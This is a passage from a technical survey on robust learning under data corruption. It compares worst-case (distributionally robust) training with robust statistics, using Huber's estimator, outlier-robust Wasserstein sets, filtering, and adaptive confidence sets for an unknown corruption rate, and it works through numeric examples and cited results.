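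Some methods try to discard outliers and emphasize difficult points at the same time. A simple rule of this kind would drop the highest losses as suspected poison and average the highest of those that remain. With ten losses from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, a learner could drop 0.9 and 1.0 and average the upper half of the rest, 0.5 to 0.8, to get 0.65. An early method with both aims is DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) describe it as a modified worst-case loss, based on divergences of the same family as KL and chi-square, that is meant to stop the model from overfitting to outliers.

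Such a rule still needs an assumption to justify dropping losses in the first step, because those losses could belong to genuine points. According to Nietert and colleagues, DORO's guarantees require a condition on the moments of the loss (averages of its powers, such as the variance) for every model in the class, and the method doesn't protect against small changes to all the points.

### A normal distribution with an unknown mean

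Chan and colleagues start worst-case reasoning from the assumptions of robust statistics. Suppose clean measurements are normal with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and an oblivious adversary may move 10 percent of the distribution anywhere.

With unlimited data, the learner can use the median to estimate the mean. A normal distribution has 60 percent of its mass below the point 0.25 standard deviations above its mean, so moving 10 percent of the mass can shift the median by at most 0.25 standard deviations. Chan and colleagues prove that no estimator that varies continuously with the data can guarantee a smaller error. Without the assumption of normality, an adversary who moves 10 percent of the mass could hide an arbitrarily large shift in the mean.

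For finite samples, they restrict the combined KL-TV set to the normal family. A mean $\theta$ belongs to the restricted set if some distribution $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n\,\|\,Q)\le r\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{TV}\big(Q,\,N(\theta,1)\big)\le\alpha .$$

The restricted set is still the smallest that covers the true mean with a failure probability that falls like $e^{-rn}$, though it must be slightly larger for continuous data.

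For $\alpha=0.1$ and $r=0.43$, Chan and colleagues compute which data leave the clean distribution's mean most uncertain, and find a symmetric distribution with two humps, centered near −2 and 2. The clean mean could be 2 if the adversary moved 10 percent of the mass to the left and sampling error accounted for the remaining difference. By symmetry, it could also be −2. It could not be 0, because about half of the data lie more than 2 away from 0, where a standard normal distribution has less than 5 percent of its mass, and the adversary could have added only 10 percent. The set of possible means therefore consists of two intervals, from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2.

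Many statisticians would prefer a single estimate with a margin of error. By symmetry the estimate for these data is 0, so the margin must be at least 2, and the interval from −2 to 2 includes all the means that the smaller set rules out. Chan and colleagues prove that no continuous estimator can guarantee a margin below 2 in this example, and that an estimator Peter Huber introduced in 1964 can guarantee any margin above 2.

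Huber's estimator is the center at which the data's deviations, each capped in size, sum to zero. Here the cap is about 0.5 standard deviations. For the nine zeros and the 100, the estimate is 0.06, compared with 10 for the ordinary average. The 100 raises the estimate only as much as a measurement of 1 would.

The cap follows from the worst case. To decide between means of −2 and 2, a statistician would compare each measurement's probability densities under the two normal distributions. For a measurement $z$, the logarithm of their ratio is $4z$, so with clean data a single measurement of 100 would be enough to decide. Chan and colleagues then let the adversary change each distribution by up to 0.1 in TV distance to make the two as hard to tell apart as possible. The log ratio between the changed distributions reaches its maximum of about 2.1 at $z\approx0.5$, and larger measurements add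 no further evidence for the higher mean. With $\alpha=0$ there is no cap and the estimator is the ordinary mean. At the other extreme, with $r=0$, the median attains the best margin.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two fields. A method that optimizes for the worst case emphasizes outliers if the clean distribution can be anything, and limits their influence if the distribution must be normal.

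The normal assumption does not make every guarantee possible. Suppose half of the data form a hump at one place and half form a hump very far away. If the adversary moved 10 percent of the clean mass to the second hump, a sample would split evenly between the two with a probability that falls like $e^{-\bar r n}$, where

$$\bar r=\tfrac12\ln\frac1{2\alpha}+\tfrac12\ln\frac1{2(1-\alpha)}\approx0.51\quad\text{at }\alpha=0.1 .$$

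The same holds with the humps swapped. A learner who wants the failure probability to fall faster than this must allow for both, however far apart they are. So no interval of bounded width is enough for $r\ge0.51$, whereas with clean data a wide enough interval exists for every $r$.

Such data are very improbable, since $e^{-rn}$ is about $2\times10^{-19}$ at $r=0.43$ and $n=100$. As the sample grows, the observed distribution comes within TV distance 0.1 of some normal distribution and stays there, so data with two equal, distant humps no longer occur. Chan and colleagues therefore also compute the largest radius that the set can have in the long run.

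| $r$ | Radius for the worst possible data | Largest radius in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.48 |
| 0.90 | unbounded | 2.27 |

A fixed margin around Huber's estimator must be at least as large as the middle column, so for higher $r$ the set of possible means gives a sharper answer. But the set is harder to compute because it need not be convex. The comparison covers only one-dimensional distributions whose shape the learner knows exactly, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether that assumption is justified in practice.

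### A bound on the variance

A weaker assumption is that the clean distribution has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$. This still limits how much a small share of the clean data can matter. Deleting a share $\alpha$ of such a distribution changes its mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, or $0.10\sigma$ at $\alpha=1\%$. Nietert and colleagues call the largest change that a deletion can cause the resilience of the distribution. It leads to a bound on how far apart two possible clean distributions can be:

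1. Let $P$ and $P'$ both have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$, and let both be within TV distance $\alpha$ of the corrupted distribution. By the triangle inequality, their distance from each other is at most $2\alpha$, so they have at least $1-2\alpha$ of their mass in common.
2. The common part is what remains of $P$ after deleting a share $2\alpha$, and also what remains of $P'$. Its mean is therefore within $\sigma\sqrt{2\alpha/(1-2\alpha)}$ of both means.
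3. The means of $P$ and $P'$ differ by at most twice this amount, or about $0.29\sigma$ at $\alpha=1\%$.

The assumption also limits the weight that worst-case training gives to outliers. In the example with ten measurements, suppose that clean measurements have a root-mean-square distance of at most 10 from 0, and ignore sampling error. If a share $w$ of the clean distribution is at 100, then $w\times100^2\le10^2$, so $w$ is at most 1 percent. The measurement at 100 makes up 10 percent of the data, but the worst-case distribution now gives it a weight of 1 percent, so the learner picks $\theta=1$ instead of 11.1.

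### Removing mass before measuring distance

Nietert and colleagues apply this idea to an adversary who can move all the points by at most $\rho$ on average and replace a share $\alpha$ of them with anything. Since a few distant points can make the ordinary Wasserstein distance very large, they use an outlier-robust version, which leaves out the share $\alpha$ of the mass whose removal reduces the distance most. In the earlier example with 1 percent of the data at 1,000 and the rest at 0, this reduces the distance to the clean distribution from 10 to 0.

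By itself, this distance gives an uncertainty set that is too large. Because it also leaves out a distant 1 percent of each candidate distribution, the set contains distributions with that 1 percent arbitrarily far away, and the worst case is infinite for any loss that grows without limit. Nietert and colleagues keep only the candidates that satisfy an assumption about the clean distribution, such as a variance of at most 1 in every direction.

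Their guarantee compares the trained model $\hat\theta$ with the best model $\theta^*$. Let $L$ be the most that the best model's loss can change per unit of distance. If the set $\mathcal U$ contains $P$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\hat\theta,z)]\le\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\hat\theta,z)]\le\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta^*,z)]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta^*,z)]+L\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}W(Q,P).$$

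The first inequality is coverage, and the second holds because training picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss. The third uses the limited steepness of the best model's loss. It remains to bound the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and the other members of the set, and the resilience argument does this. If the total variance over $d$ coordinates is $d$, a share $\alpha$ of the mass can lie at a distance of at most about $\sqrt{d/\alpha}$, so it contributes at most about $\alpha\sqrt{d/\alpha}=\sqrt{d\alpha}$ to the distance. The trained model's excess loss is therefore at most of order

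$$L\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\alpha}\big).$$

This bound is finite even for an unbounded loss, for which a TV set gives no certificate. It depends only on the steepness of the best model's loss, so other models in the class can have much steeper losses without affecting the bound. Nietert and colleagues prove that the order is the best possible. For some families of regression problems, every learning method has an excess loss of at least this order for some clean distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction.

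Thinner tails reduce the corruption term. The table gives its size at $\alpha=1\%$ with $L=1$ and constant factors left out. "Sub-Gaussian" means the tails in every direction are about as thin as those of a normal distribution.

| Assumption about the clean distribution | Corruption term | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | $\sqrt{d\alpha}$ | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
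| Sub-Gaussian | $\alpha\sqrt{d+\ln(1/\alpha)}$ | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.10 |

For finite samples, $\rho$ must also cover the sampling error. Nietert and colleagues add 100 times the expected Wasserstein distance between $P$ and a clean sample, so the guarantee holds with 99 percent probability. That expected distance is of order $\sqrt d\,n^{-1/d}$ in three or more dimensions. Without the factor of 100 and other constants, it is 0.79 for a million points in 10 dimensions and falls to 0.32, the size of the corruption term, only at ten billion points. The variance assumption limits the effect of poison but does not remove the slow convergence of Wasserstein distance in high dimensions.

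#### Computing the worst case

The learner doesn't know the clean mean, so Nietert and colleagues first compute a rough center $z_0$. For each coordinate they drop the most extreme values and average the rest. They then require only that the root-mean-square distance of the clean data from $z_0$ is at most some $\sigma$. To simplify the computation, they also leave out mass only from the observed data, and allow for deleted clean points by increasing $\rho$. The worst-case loss is then

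$$\min_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}\ \big\{\lambda_1\sigma^2+\lambda_2\rho+\mathrm{CVaR}\big\},$$

where the CVaR averages adjusted losses,

$$\tilde\ell(z)=\max_{\xi}\big\{\ell(\theta,\xi)-\lambda_1\|\xi-z_0\|^2-\lambda_2\|\xi-z\|\big\}.$$

Each training point $z$ may move to a position $\xi$, chosen to maximize its adjusted loss. This is the loss at $\xi$ minus two penalties, $\lambda_2$ times the length of the move and $\lambda_1$ times the squared distance from $\xi$ to the center $z_0$. An outlier incurs a large penalty whether it stays or moves. For example, let the loss be $|z|$ with $z_0=0$, $\lambda_1=0.05$ and $\lambda_2=1$. A point at 2 stays where it is and has an adjusted loss of 1.8. A point at 100 moves to 20 and has an adjusted loss of −80. CVaR drops the lowest share $\alpha$ of the adjusted losses, so it drops the outlier, even though the outlier's original loss is the highest.

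For losses such as the absolute error of a linear model, the calculation is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Nietert and colleagues tested the method on simulated regression data with 10 coordinates and 10 to 100 points. They shifted all the labels by 0.1, and in a tenth of the points they also multiplied the inputs by 8 and the labels by −64. Averaged over 20 runs, their method had a low excess loss when the learner set $\alpha$ to the true corruption rate or twice that rate. They designed this corruption so that the excess loss of ordinary Wasserstein training grows without limit as the multiplier increases, and they measured the loss on the clean sample rather than on new data. The experiment therefore confirms the theory in a favorable case but gives little evidence of how the method performs on real data.

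### Losses that depend on a few features

The dimension matters less if the best model's loss depends on only $k$ weighted sums of the coordinates. Nietert and colleagues show that the corruption term is then of order $\sqrt{k\alpha}$, which is 0.1 for $\alpha=1\%$ and $k=1$, even with 100 coordinates. The sampling error in the radius still shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, remove this obstacle by cleaning the data before training. Their algorithm finds directions in which the data vary more than the assumption allows, and removes mass until the excess is small. If the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction and $n$ is at least of order $d\log d/\alpha$, the Wasserstein distance between the cleaned distribution and $P$, both projected onto any $k$ dimensions, is at most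 of order $\sqrt{k\alpha}+\rho$ plus a sampling term. This holds for all $k$ at once. The sampling term shrinks like $n^{-1/k}$, or $n^{-1/2}$ for $k=1$, but it also contains a factor that grows with $d$.

The learner then trains on an ordinary Wasserstein set around the cleaned distribution, with a radius $\tau$ only as large as the error in $k$ dimensions. This set may not contain $P$. But if every model's loss depends on only $k$ features, the expected loss under $P$ is at most $L\tau$ higher than under the cleaned distribution. For a convex loss on an unbounded space, the worst-case expected loss over the set is exactly $L\tau$ higher than under the cleaned distribution, so it is still an upper bound on the loss under $P$. Nietert and colleagues prove that the trained model's excess loss is of order $L\tau$, a result that is new even for clean data.

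*Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) proves that a fast algorithm can reach the best possible error for sub-Gaussian data when an adversary both perturbs and replaces points. Earlier researchers had suspected this was impossible. The paper shows that a family of existing algorithms for estimating a mean from corrupted data also tolerates small perturbations, with only one parameter changed. Its adversary is stronger than the one in the earlier work because it only has to keep the average perturbation below $\rho$ in each direction, so the full length of the perturbations can be larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. The error of the estimated mean is the sum of $\rho$, a sampling term of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ and a corruption term that doesn't depend on the dimension.

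| Assumption about the clean distribution | Corruption term | Size at $\alpha=1\%$, without constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | $\sqrt\alpha$ | 0.10 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, no correlations, bounded fourth moments | $\alpha^{3/4}$ | 0.032 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, no correlations, sub-Gaussian | $\alpha\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}$ | 0.021 |

The last two rows require the learner to know the variances and correlations of the clean data, not just an upper bound on them.

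### The objection to putting outliers in the uncertainty set

Li and colleagues argue that the uncertainty set should describe only how the data may change after training, and that the learner should correct poisoned training data separately. They say that a set enlarged to allow for training outliers treats those outliers as if they would also appear in the test data.

They propose two checks for any method that handles both outliers and distribution shift. It should reduce to ordinary distributionally robust learning when there are no outliers, and to a standard method of robust statistics when there is no distribution shift. They write that many existing methods fail at least one check. They also criticize guarantees that get worse as the dimension grows, such as those in the 2023 paper by Nietert and colleagues, and warn that sets related to CVaR can amplify the effect of outliers, mentioning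 DORO and the combined set of Bennouna and Van Parys.

Their own method begins with a Wasserstein set around the clean distribution. They consider losses that are convex in the prediction $w\cdot x$, where $w$ contains the model's parameters and $x$ is the input. For these losses, the worst-case loss over the set equals the average clean loss plus a penalty on large parameters. The learner can compute the penalty without any data, so only the estimate of the average loss needs to be protected from poisoned data.

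Li and colleagues rewrite each loss as a maximum over slopes. A convex loss is never below any of its tangent lines, and it touches one of them at every point, so

$$\ell_y(w\cdot x)=\max_\beta\big\{\beta\,(w\cdot x)-\ell_y^*(\beta)\big\},$$

where $\ell_y^*(\beta)$ sets the height of the tangent line with slope $\beta$. If the slopes $\beta_i$ are fixed, the parameters affect the average loss only through the vector $\frac1n\sum_i\beta_ix_i$. This is a mean, so the learner can estimate it with a method that tolerates corrupted points.

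One such method, filtering, works because poisoned points that shift the mean a lot also add a lot to the variance. If a share $\alpha$ of the points lies at distance $D$ in some direction, it shifts the mean by about $\alpha D$ and adds about $\alpha D^2$ to the variance in that direction. To shift the mean by 1, an adversary with 1 percent of the points must put them at a distance of 100, which adds 100 to the variance. If the clean variance is at most 1, the learner can find this direction and remove the most extreme points along it. Poisoned points at a distance of 10 add only 1 to the variance and may go unnoticed, but they shift the mean by just 0.1, or $\sqrt\alpha$.

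The algorithm alternates between updating the slopes and updating the parameters. It uses the robust mean only for the parameters, and updates the slopes with the raw data. The slopes of poisoned points may then be wrong, but they can't exceed the steepest slope of the loss, $\zeta$. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the result is within

$$O\big(\|w^*\|\,\sigma\,\zeta\sqrt\alpha\big)$$

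of the lowest possible worst-case loss. Here $w^*$ contains the best parameters, and $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of the clean inputs in any direction. The error doesn't grow with the dimension if $\|w^*\|$ stays the same, although the method needs a sample of order $d/\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs and $\alpha=1\%$, this is about 10,000 points.

The guarantee holds against an adaptive adversary who replaces training points. It requires that the clean inputs have bounded variance and that the loss be convex, have limited steepness, and depend on the inputs only through $w\cdot x$. Logistic regression and linear regression with absolute error meet these conditions on the loss, but squared error and neural networks do not.

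### What defenders of the combined set can answer

The certificate requires only that the uncertainty set contain the clean distribution $P$, so the set need not describe the test data, and it doesn't matter whether the adversary acts before or after the learner. Since the KL-TV set is minimal, shrinking it requires an assumption about $P$. Li and colleagues get a smaller error because they assume bounded variance. A worst-case learner can make the same assumption and remove from the set every distribution that violates it.

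Nietert and colleagues do this, and their results also answer much of the objection about dimension. Their lower bound shows that the factor $\sqrt d$ is unavoidable for some families of losses. But the losses that Li and colleagues study depend on at most two numbers, $w\cdot x$ and the label, and for these the corruption term of Nietert and colleagues is also of order $\sqrt\alpha$. The 2023 version had a sampling error of order $n^{-1/d}$, and its sharper result was computable only for inserted points. The 2024 version has neither limitation, but it cleans the data before building the set, which is close to what Li and colleagues recommend.

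The check without distribution shift is a stronger argument against sets that make no assumptions. Even with no shift and unlimited data, a TV uncertainty set leads the learner to answer 11.1 in the example with ten measurements, which no standard robust statistical method would give. A defender of such sets can only reply that 11.1 is right if the measurement of 100 is genuine. If the set also bounds the variance, the learner's excess loss is of the best possible order, though its model may differ from a classical estimator's.

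Some evidence also suggests that emphasizing high losses isn't always harmful. In experiments by Bennouna and colleagues on randomly mislabeled images, training with a TV set lowered the test error, though none of the methods they compared discards high-loss points.

The theorem of Li and colleagues gives the order of the error with an unspecified constant, so it shows how the method behaves as $\alpha$ changes but doesn't give a number for a particular model. The worst-case loss over a set that covers $P$ does provide such a number, although it may be too high to be useful.

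Finally, the learner can't use the corrupted data to check the assumption about the variance. Suppose 1 percent of a hospital's patients have a rare disease that puts one of their blood values 100 units from everyone else's. An adversary could have invented the same records, so the learner can't tell whether these patients are real. If the learner assumes a standard deviation of at most 1, filtering removes them. To keep them, the learner must allow a standard deviation of about 10. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the error term $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$ then rises from 0.1 to 1, which is as far as these patients shift the average.

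## Setting the radius when the corruption is not known

Every radius so far has depended on the corruption rate $\alpha$ or on how far the poisoned examples lie from clean data. Learners rarely know either number, so in practice they have to guess.

### Guessing too low or too high

In the earlier example with three input types, the observed shares were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the adversary had corrupted up to a tenth of the data. If the learner guesses a corruption rate of $g$, the worst-case loss is $0.14+g$ for model A and $0.16+0.2g$ for model B. The last column gives the highest clean loss that the chosen model can have when up to a tenth of the data is corrupted.

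| Guessed rate | Certificate of A | Certificate of B | Model chosen | Highest clean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.16 | A | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.164 | A | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.17 | B | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.18 | B | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 | B | 0.18 |

With a guess of 0.02, the learner picks the wrong model and reports a certificate of 0.16 for a loss that may be 0.24. With a guess of 0.05, it picks the right model, but the certificate is still too low. The training data are the same in every row, so the learner cannot tell from them that its guess is too low. A guess of 0.20 gives a valid certificate that is 0.02 higher than necessary.

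Guessing too high raises the certificate by an amount that is easy to compute. For a TV set, raising the guess $g$ slightly moves a little more mass from the lowest remaining losses to the largest possible loss $\ell_{\max}$, so the certificate rises at the rate $\ell_{\max}-\ell_{(g)}$. Here $\ell_{(g)}$ is the loss that a share $g$ of the training points fall below. With ten evenly spaced losses from 0.1 to 1.0 and $\ell_{\max}=2$, raising the guess from 20 to 30 percent raises the certificate from 0.92 to 1.09. If the adversary can only insert points, the certificate rises from 0.65 to 0.70. For KL and chi-square sets, the amount added to the average loss grows with the square root of the guess, so doubling the guess raises that amount by about 41 percent.

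### What the data reveal about the corruption rate

Without further assumptions, the data give no information about $\alpha$. Any distribution the learner observes could be the clean one, in which case $\alpha=0$, or the result of changing half of some other distribution. Every possible data set has the same probability under both explanations, so no statistical test can distinguish them.

An assumption about the clean distribution can give a lower bound on the amount of corruption, but not an upper bound. If clean measurements are standard normal and 5 percent of the data lie beyond 10, then at least about 5 percent are poison. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Liu and Briol, 2024) develops tests of whether the data could come from any distribution within a chosen distance of a specified model. A rejection indicates that the allowance for corruption was too small. Failure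 to reject doesn't show that it was large enough, because poison that resembles clean data passes the test.

An upper limit on $\alpha$ has to come from outside the data. A website's operator may know how many accounts are unverified, or someone may check a random selection of records against their original sources. If 300 checked records are all genuine, then with 95 percent confidence less than 1 percent of the data are poisoned, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.049. This bound holds only if the checker would recognize any poisoned record in the sample.

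### Confidence sets that adapt to the corruption rate

A learner who knows only a generous upper limit on the corruption rate wants a set that is always valid and becomes small when there is little corruption. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works out how small such a set can be. Clean points have $d$ coordinates and follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance 1 in every direction. An oblivious adversary inserts a share $\alpha$ of the data, and the learner knows only that $\alpha$ is at most 5 percent. The set must contain the mean with the stated probability for every rate up to that limit.

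If the learner knew $\alpha$, the smallest possible diameter would be of order $\sqrt{d/n}+\alpha$. Without that knowledge it is of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt{\ln(n/d)}}+\frac1{\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}} .$$

Reducing the true rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent shrinks the corruption term by a factor of 100 when the learner knows the rate, but by only 29 percent when the learner doesn't. The first term remains even if the data are clean. For $d=1$, halving it requires raising the sample size to the fourth power, for instance from ten thousand points to $10^{16}$.

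The reason is that clean data can look like contaminated data with a different mean. Suppose the data are clean, with one coordinate and mean 0. They might instead be 95 percent normal data with mean $s$ and 5 percent poison that fills the gaps. The adversary can fill the gap at a value $z$ if 0.95 times the shifted normal density is no higher there than the unshifted one, which means

$$sz-\frac{s^2}2\ \le\ \ln\frac1{0.95}\approx0.051 .$$

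This fails only for $z$ above roughly $0.051/s$. If a sample is unlikely to contain a value that large, nobody can tell the two explanations apart. Their lower bound uses a mixture of this kind. The table shows the largest shift such a mixture can hide with less than a 10 percent chance of detection.

| Data points | Shift that can stay hidden | Standard error of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10^4$ | 0.012 | 0.01 |
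| $10^6$ | 0.0096 | 0.001 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.0069 | 0.000001 |

An uncertainty set that is valid for every corruption rate up to 5 percent must usually contain both means, even when the data are clean.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also construct a set that attains the best order. In one dimension, the learner picks a number $t$, finds the value below which a share $2(1-\Phi(t))$ of the data lie, and adds $t$. $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and for $t=2$ the share is 4.6 percent. An adversary can make the result far too low by inserting low points, but can make it too high by at most $2/t$, because at least 95 percent of the data are genuine. Subtracting $2/t$ therefore gives a valid lower limit for the mean at every $t$, and the learner keeps the highest of these limits. If the corrupted share $\alpha$ is below $1-\Phi(t)$, the limit for that $t$ is also within $2/t$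 of the mean. Less corruption therefore allows a larger $t$ and a tighter limit, and the learner need not know which $t$ gives it. Upper limits work the same way, and in higher dimensions the learner repeats the procedure in every direction.

These results give only orders of magnitude, but the constants matter in practice. With unlimited data and a true corruption rate of 1 percent, the construction guarantees a width of about 1.7 in one dimension. A learner who assumed the full 5 percent could instead use the median, which would be off by at most 0.066 in either direction.

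Checking every direction takes time exponential in $d$. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that this is unavoidable by studying algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages. To reach a diameter of order $1/\sqrt m$, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or averages so precise that estimating them takes about $d^{\,m}$ samples, up to a constant in the exponent. They also describe an algorithm that needs roughly this many samples and reweights the data until the first $m$ moments match those of a normal distribution.

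#### Why estimates adapt and sets don't

An unknown corruption level is much easier to handle when estimating a mean. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, convert any robust estimator that needs a tight upper bound on $\alpha$ into one that needs no bound and is about as accurate. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) relies on this result for learning whole distributions. In an experiment in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), the true corruption rate was 20 percent and the assumed rate ranged from 1 to 46 percent. Most of the estimators performed almost identically across this range, and only one got worse when the assumed rate was too low.

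Lepskii's method is a classical way to adapt to an unknown corruption rate. The learner computes an estimate for each of several rates, say 1, 2, 4 and 8 percent, and draws a ball around each estimate with the radius that would be correct for that rate. Starting with the 8 percent ball, the learner adds successively smaller balls as long as they all share a point, then reports a point they share. If the true rate is 4 percent, the 4 and 8 percent balls both contain the true mean, so the learner adds at least the 4 percent ball. The reported point and the true mean both lie in that ball, so the error is at most twice its radius.

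But the process may well continue to 1 percent, because the smaller balls can also overlap by chance or by the adversary's design. The learner then has an estimate with the accuracy appropriate to 4 percent but cannot know this, and the 1 percent ball around the estimate may miss the mean. The error bound holds for every $\alpha$, but the learner can't compute its value without knowing $\alpha$.

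*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) established how much longer a confidence interval must be in one dimension when the corruption rate is unknown, and found that the extra length depends on the shape of the clean distribution. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) studies the same problem for yes-or-no data, and *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) notes that intervals based on an error bound also require the corruption rate in regression. Intervals must still be longer when the adversary is weaker, as Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) show in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*. Their adversary can shift the means of some observations, but every observation keeps the same normal measurement noise. If the learner doesn't know the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ either, no adaptive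 interval can be shorter than order $\sigma n^{-1/8}$, so halving this length takes 256 times as much data.

### Choosing the radius by validation

Practitioners usually choose a radius by validation. They hold out some data, train a model at each of several radii, and keep the model with the lowest average loss on the held-out data. This picks a good model for the distribution the validation data came from, but it doesn't test whether the uncertainty set contains the clean distribution.

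In the three-type example, suppose the clean shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the learner has plenty of clean validation data. Model A has a validation loss of 0.24 and model B one of 0.18, so the learner prefers any radius that leads to B, as every radius above 0.025 does. Radii of 0.03 and 0.3 therefore give the same validation loss, but at 0.03 the certificate is 0.166, which is below B's true loss of 0.18.

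Clean validation data make the set unnecessary for the certificate, though. The learner can use the radius only for training and then measure the loss directly. With losses between 0 and 1, 20 candidate radii and 1,000 clean points, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chosen model's expected loss by its validation loss plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(20/0.05)}{2\times1000}}\approx0.055$$

with 95 percent confidence. The bound doesn't involve $\alpha$, and it holds whether or not any of the 20 sets covered the clean distribution. It does require that the adversary had no access to the 1,000 points.

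If the learner instead splits off part of the training data at random, the validation data contain about the same share of poison as the training data. In the example, the validation shares are then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so model A looks better and the learner would choose a radius below 0.025. The learner can still compute a valid bound by adding $\alpha$ times the range of the loss to the validation loss, but this requires a value for $\alpha$, which the learner was trying to do without.

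Corrupted validation data can still rank models correctly if the corruption is random. Suppose there are two classes and each label is flipped with probability 10 percent, regardless of the input. A model with clean error $e$ then has a validation error of $0.1+0.8e$, so the better model still has the lower validation error. This may be why tuning on held-out training data worked for Bennouna and colleagues, whose wrong labels were random. But an attacker who can replace 1 percent of the validation points can remove points that only the better model gets right and add points that only the worse one does. Each replacement changes the difference between the models' error counts by two, so the attacker can reverse a gap of nearly two percentage points.

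### A guarantee for every radius at once

The learner can report the bound as a function of the radius instead of committing to one value. For any fixed model, the worst-case loss at radius $\gamma$ bounds the clean loss whenever the clean distribution is within $\gamma$ of the data. For model B, the bound is 0.162 at radius 0.01 and 0.18 at radius 0.10, and readers can use the value that matches the amount of corruption they find plausible. The learner still has to choose a model whose bound is low across the whole range of radii.

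Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, compare each model with the best one for each radius. Let $v(\theta,\gamma)$ be the worst-case loss of model $\theta$ over the set of radius $\gamma$, and $v^*(\gamma)$ the lowest worst-case loss of any model at that radius. They call the difference between the two adversarial regret, and choose the model that allows the smallest factor $c$ in

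$$v(\theta,\gamma)-v^*(\gamma)\ \le\ c\,\varphi(\gamma)\qquad\text{for all radii }\gamma\text{ in a given range}.$$

The learner chooses the rate function $\varphi$. With $\varphi=1$, the model is at most $c$ worse than the best choice for the true distance. With $\varphi=v^*$, it is worse by at most a fixed percentage.

For radii from 0 to 0.1, model A's highest regret is 0.06, at radius 0.1, and model B's is 0.02, at radius 0. With $\varphi=1$, the learner picks B, with $c=0.02$. If the range had ended at 0.04, A's highest regret would have been 0.012 and the learner would have picked A. The method therefore requires choosing a range and rate function instead of a single radius, but choosing these badly does less damage than choosing the wrong radius in ordinary worst-case training.

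The guarantee degrades gradually with the true distance $\gamma$. The clean loss is at most $v^*(\gamma)+c\,\varphi(\gamma)$. The learner doesn't need to know $\gamma$ to train the model but does need it to evaluate the bound, so the bound isn't a certificate and doesn't conflict with the limits on adaptive confidence sets.

Kurtz and van Parys compare their method with others on placing a service hub when customer locations are uncertain and the cost is the squared distance. Classical regret minimization compares each location with the best one for every distribution, including favorable ones. Here it chose a location whose worst-case cost was higher, at every radius, than that of the location chosen by ignoring the uncertainty. Satisficing instead sets a target cost and minimizes how fast the cost can rise above it. In this example it was equivalent to ordinary worst-case optimization at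 a radius of 0.1, which the target determined indirectly. The new method kept the excess below 0.046 at all radii.

They do not guarantee that $c$ will be small. A large $c$ means that no single model is close to the best at every radius. For example, if customers can be anywhere on an unbounded line, no location keeps the excess cost bounded, so the learner has to choose a $\varphi$ that grows with the radius.

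A sharper result holds for corrupted data. The learner starts with one estimate and one ball for each rate on a grid, as in Lepskii's method, and uses the regions where the balls for all higher rates overlap as its uncertainty sets. With probability $1-\delta$, the clean loss is at most $1+c$ times the best worst-case loss available to a learner who knew the true rate, rounded up to the grid. Each ball must contain the clean distribution with higher confidence than before, because the failure probability $\delta$ is divided among the balls. If the loss is the distance between the estimate and the truth, $c$ is at most 1, which gives Lepskii's factor of two.

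The method is practical whenever training against a single radius is practical. The learner solves the worst-case problem at each radius on a grid, then finds one model that meets all the limits. The error from using a grid shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. If the worst-case loss increases linearly with the radius, as in Farokhi's penalized objective, and $\varphi$ is concave, the learner needs to consider only the smallest and largest radii.

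### When the learner knows how the data changed

Sometimes the learner knows exactly how the data changed. For example, survey organizers may protect respondents by asking everyone to answer a sensitive yes-or-no question falsely with probability 0.25. If the true share of yes answers is $p$, the expected share in the data is $0.25+0.5p$. If 40 percent of the recorded answers are yes, a learner who knows the rule infers that $p=0.30$, while one who knows only that a quarter of the answers may be false has to allow any $p$ from 0.15 to 0.65.

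*Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* builds this inference into the uncertainty set. Let $T(Q)$ be the distribution of data drawn from $Q$ after the noise. The set is

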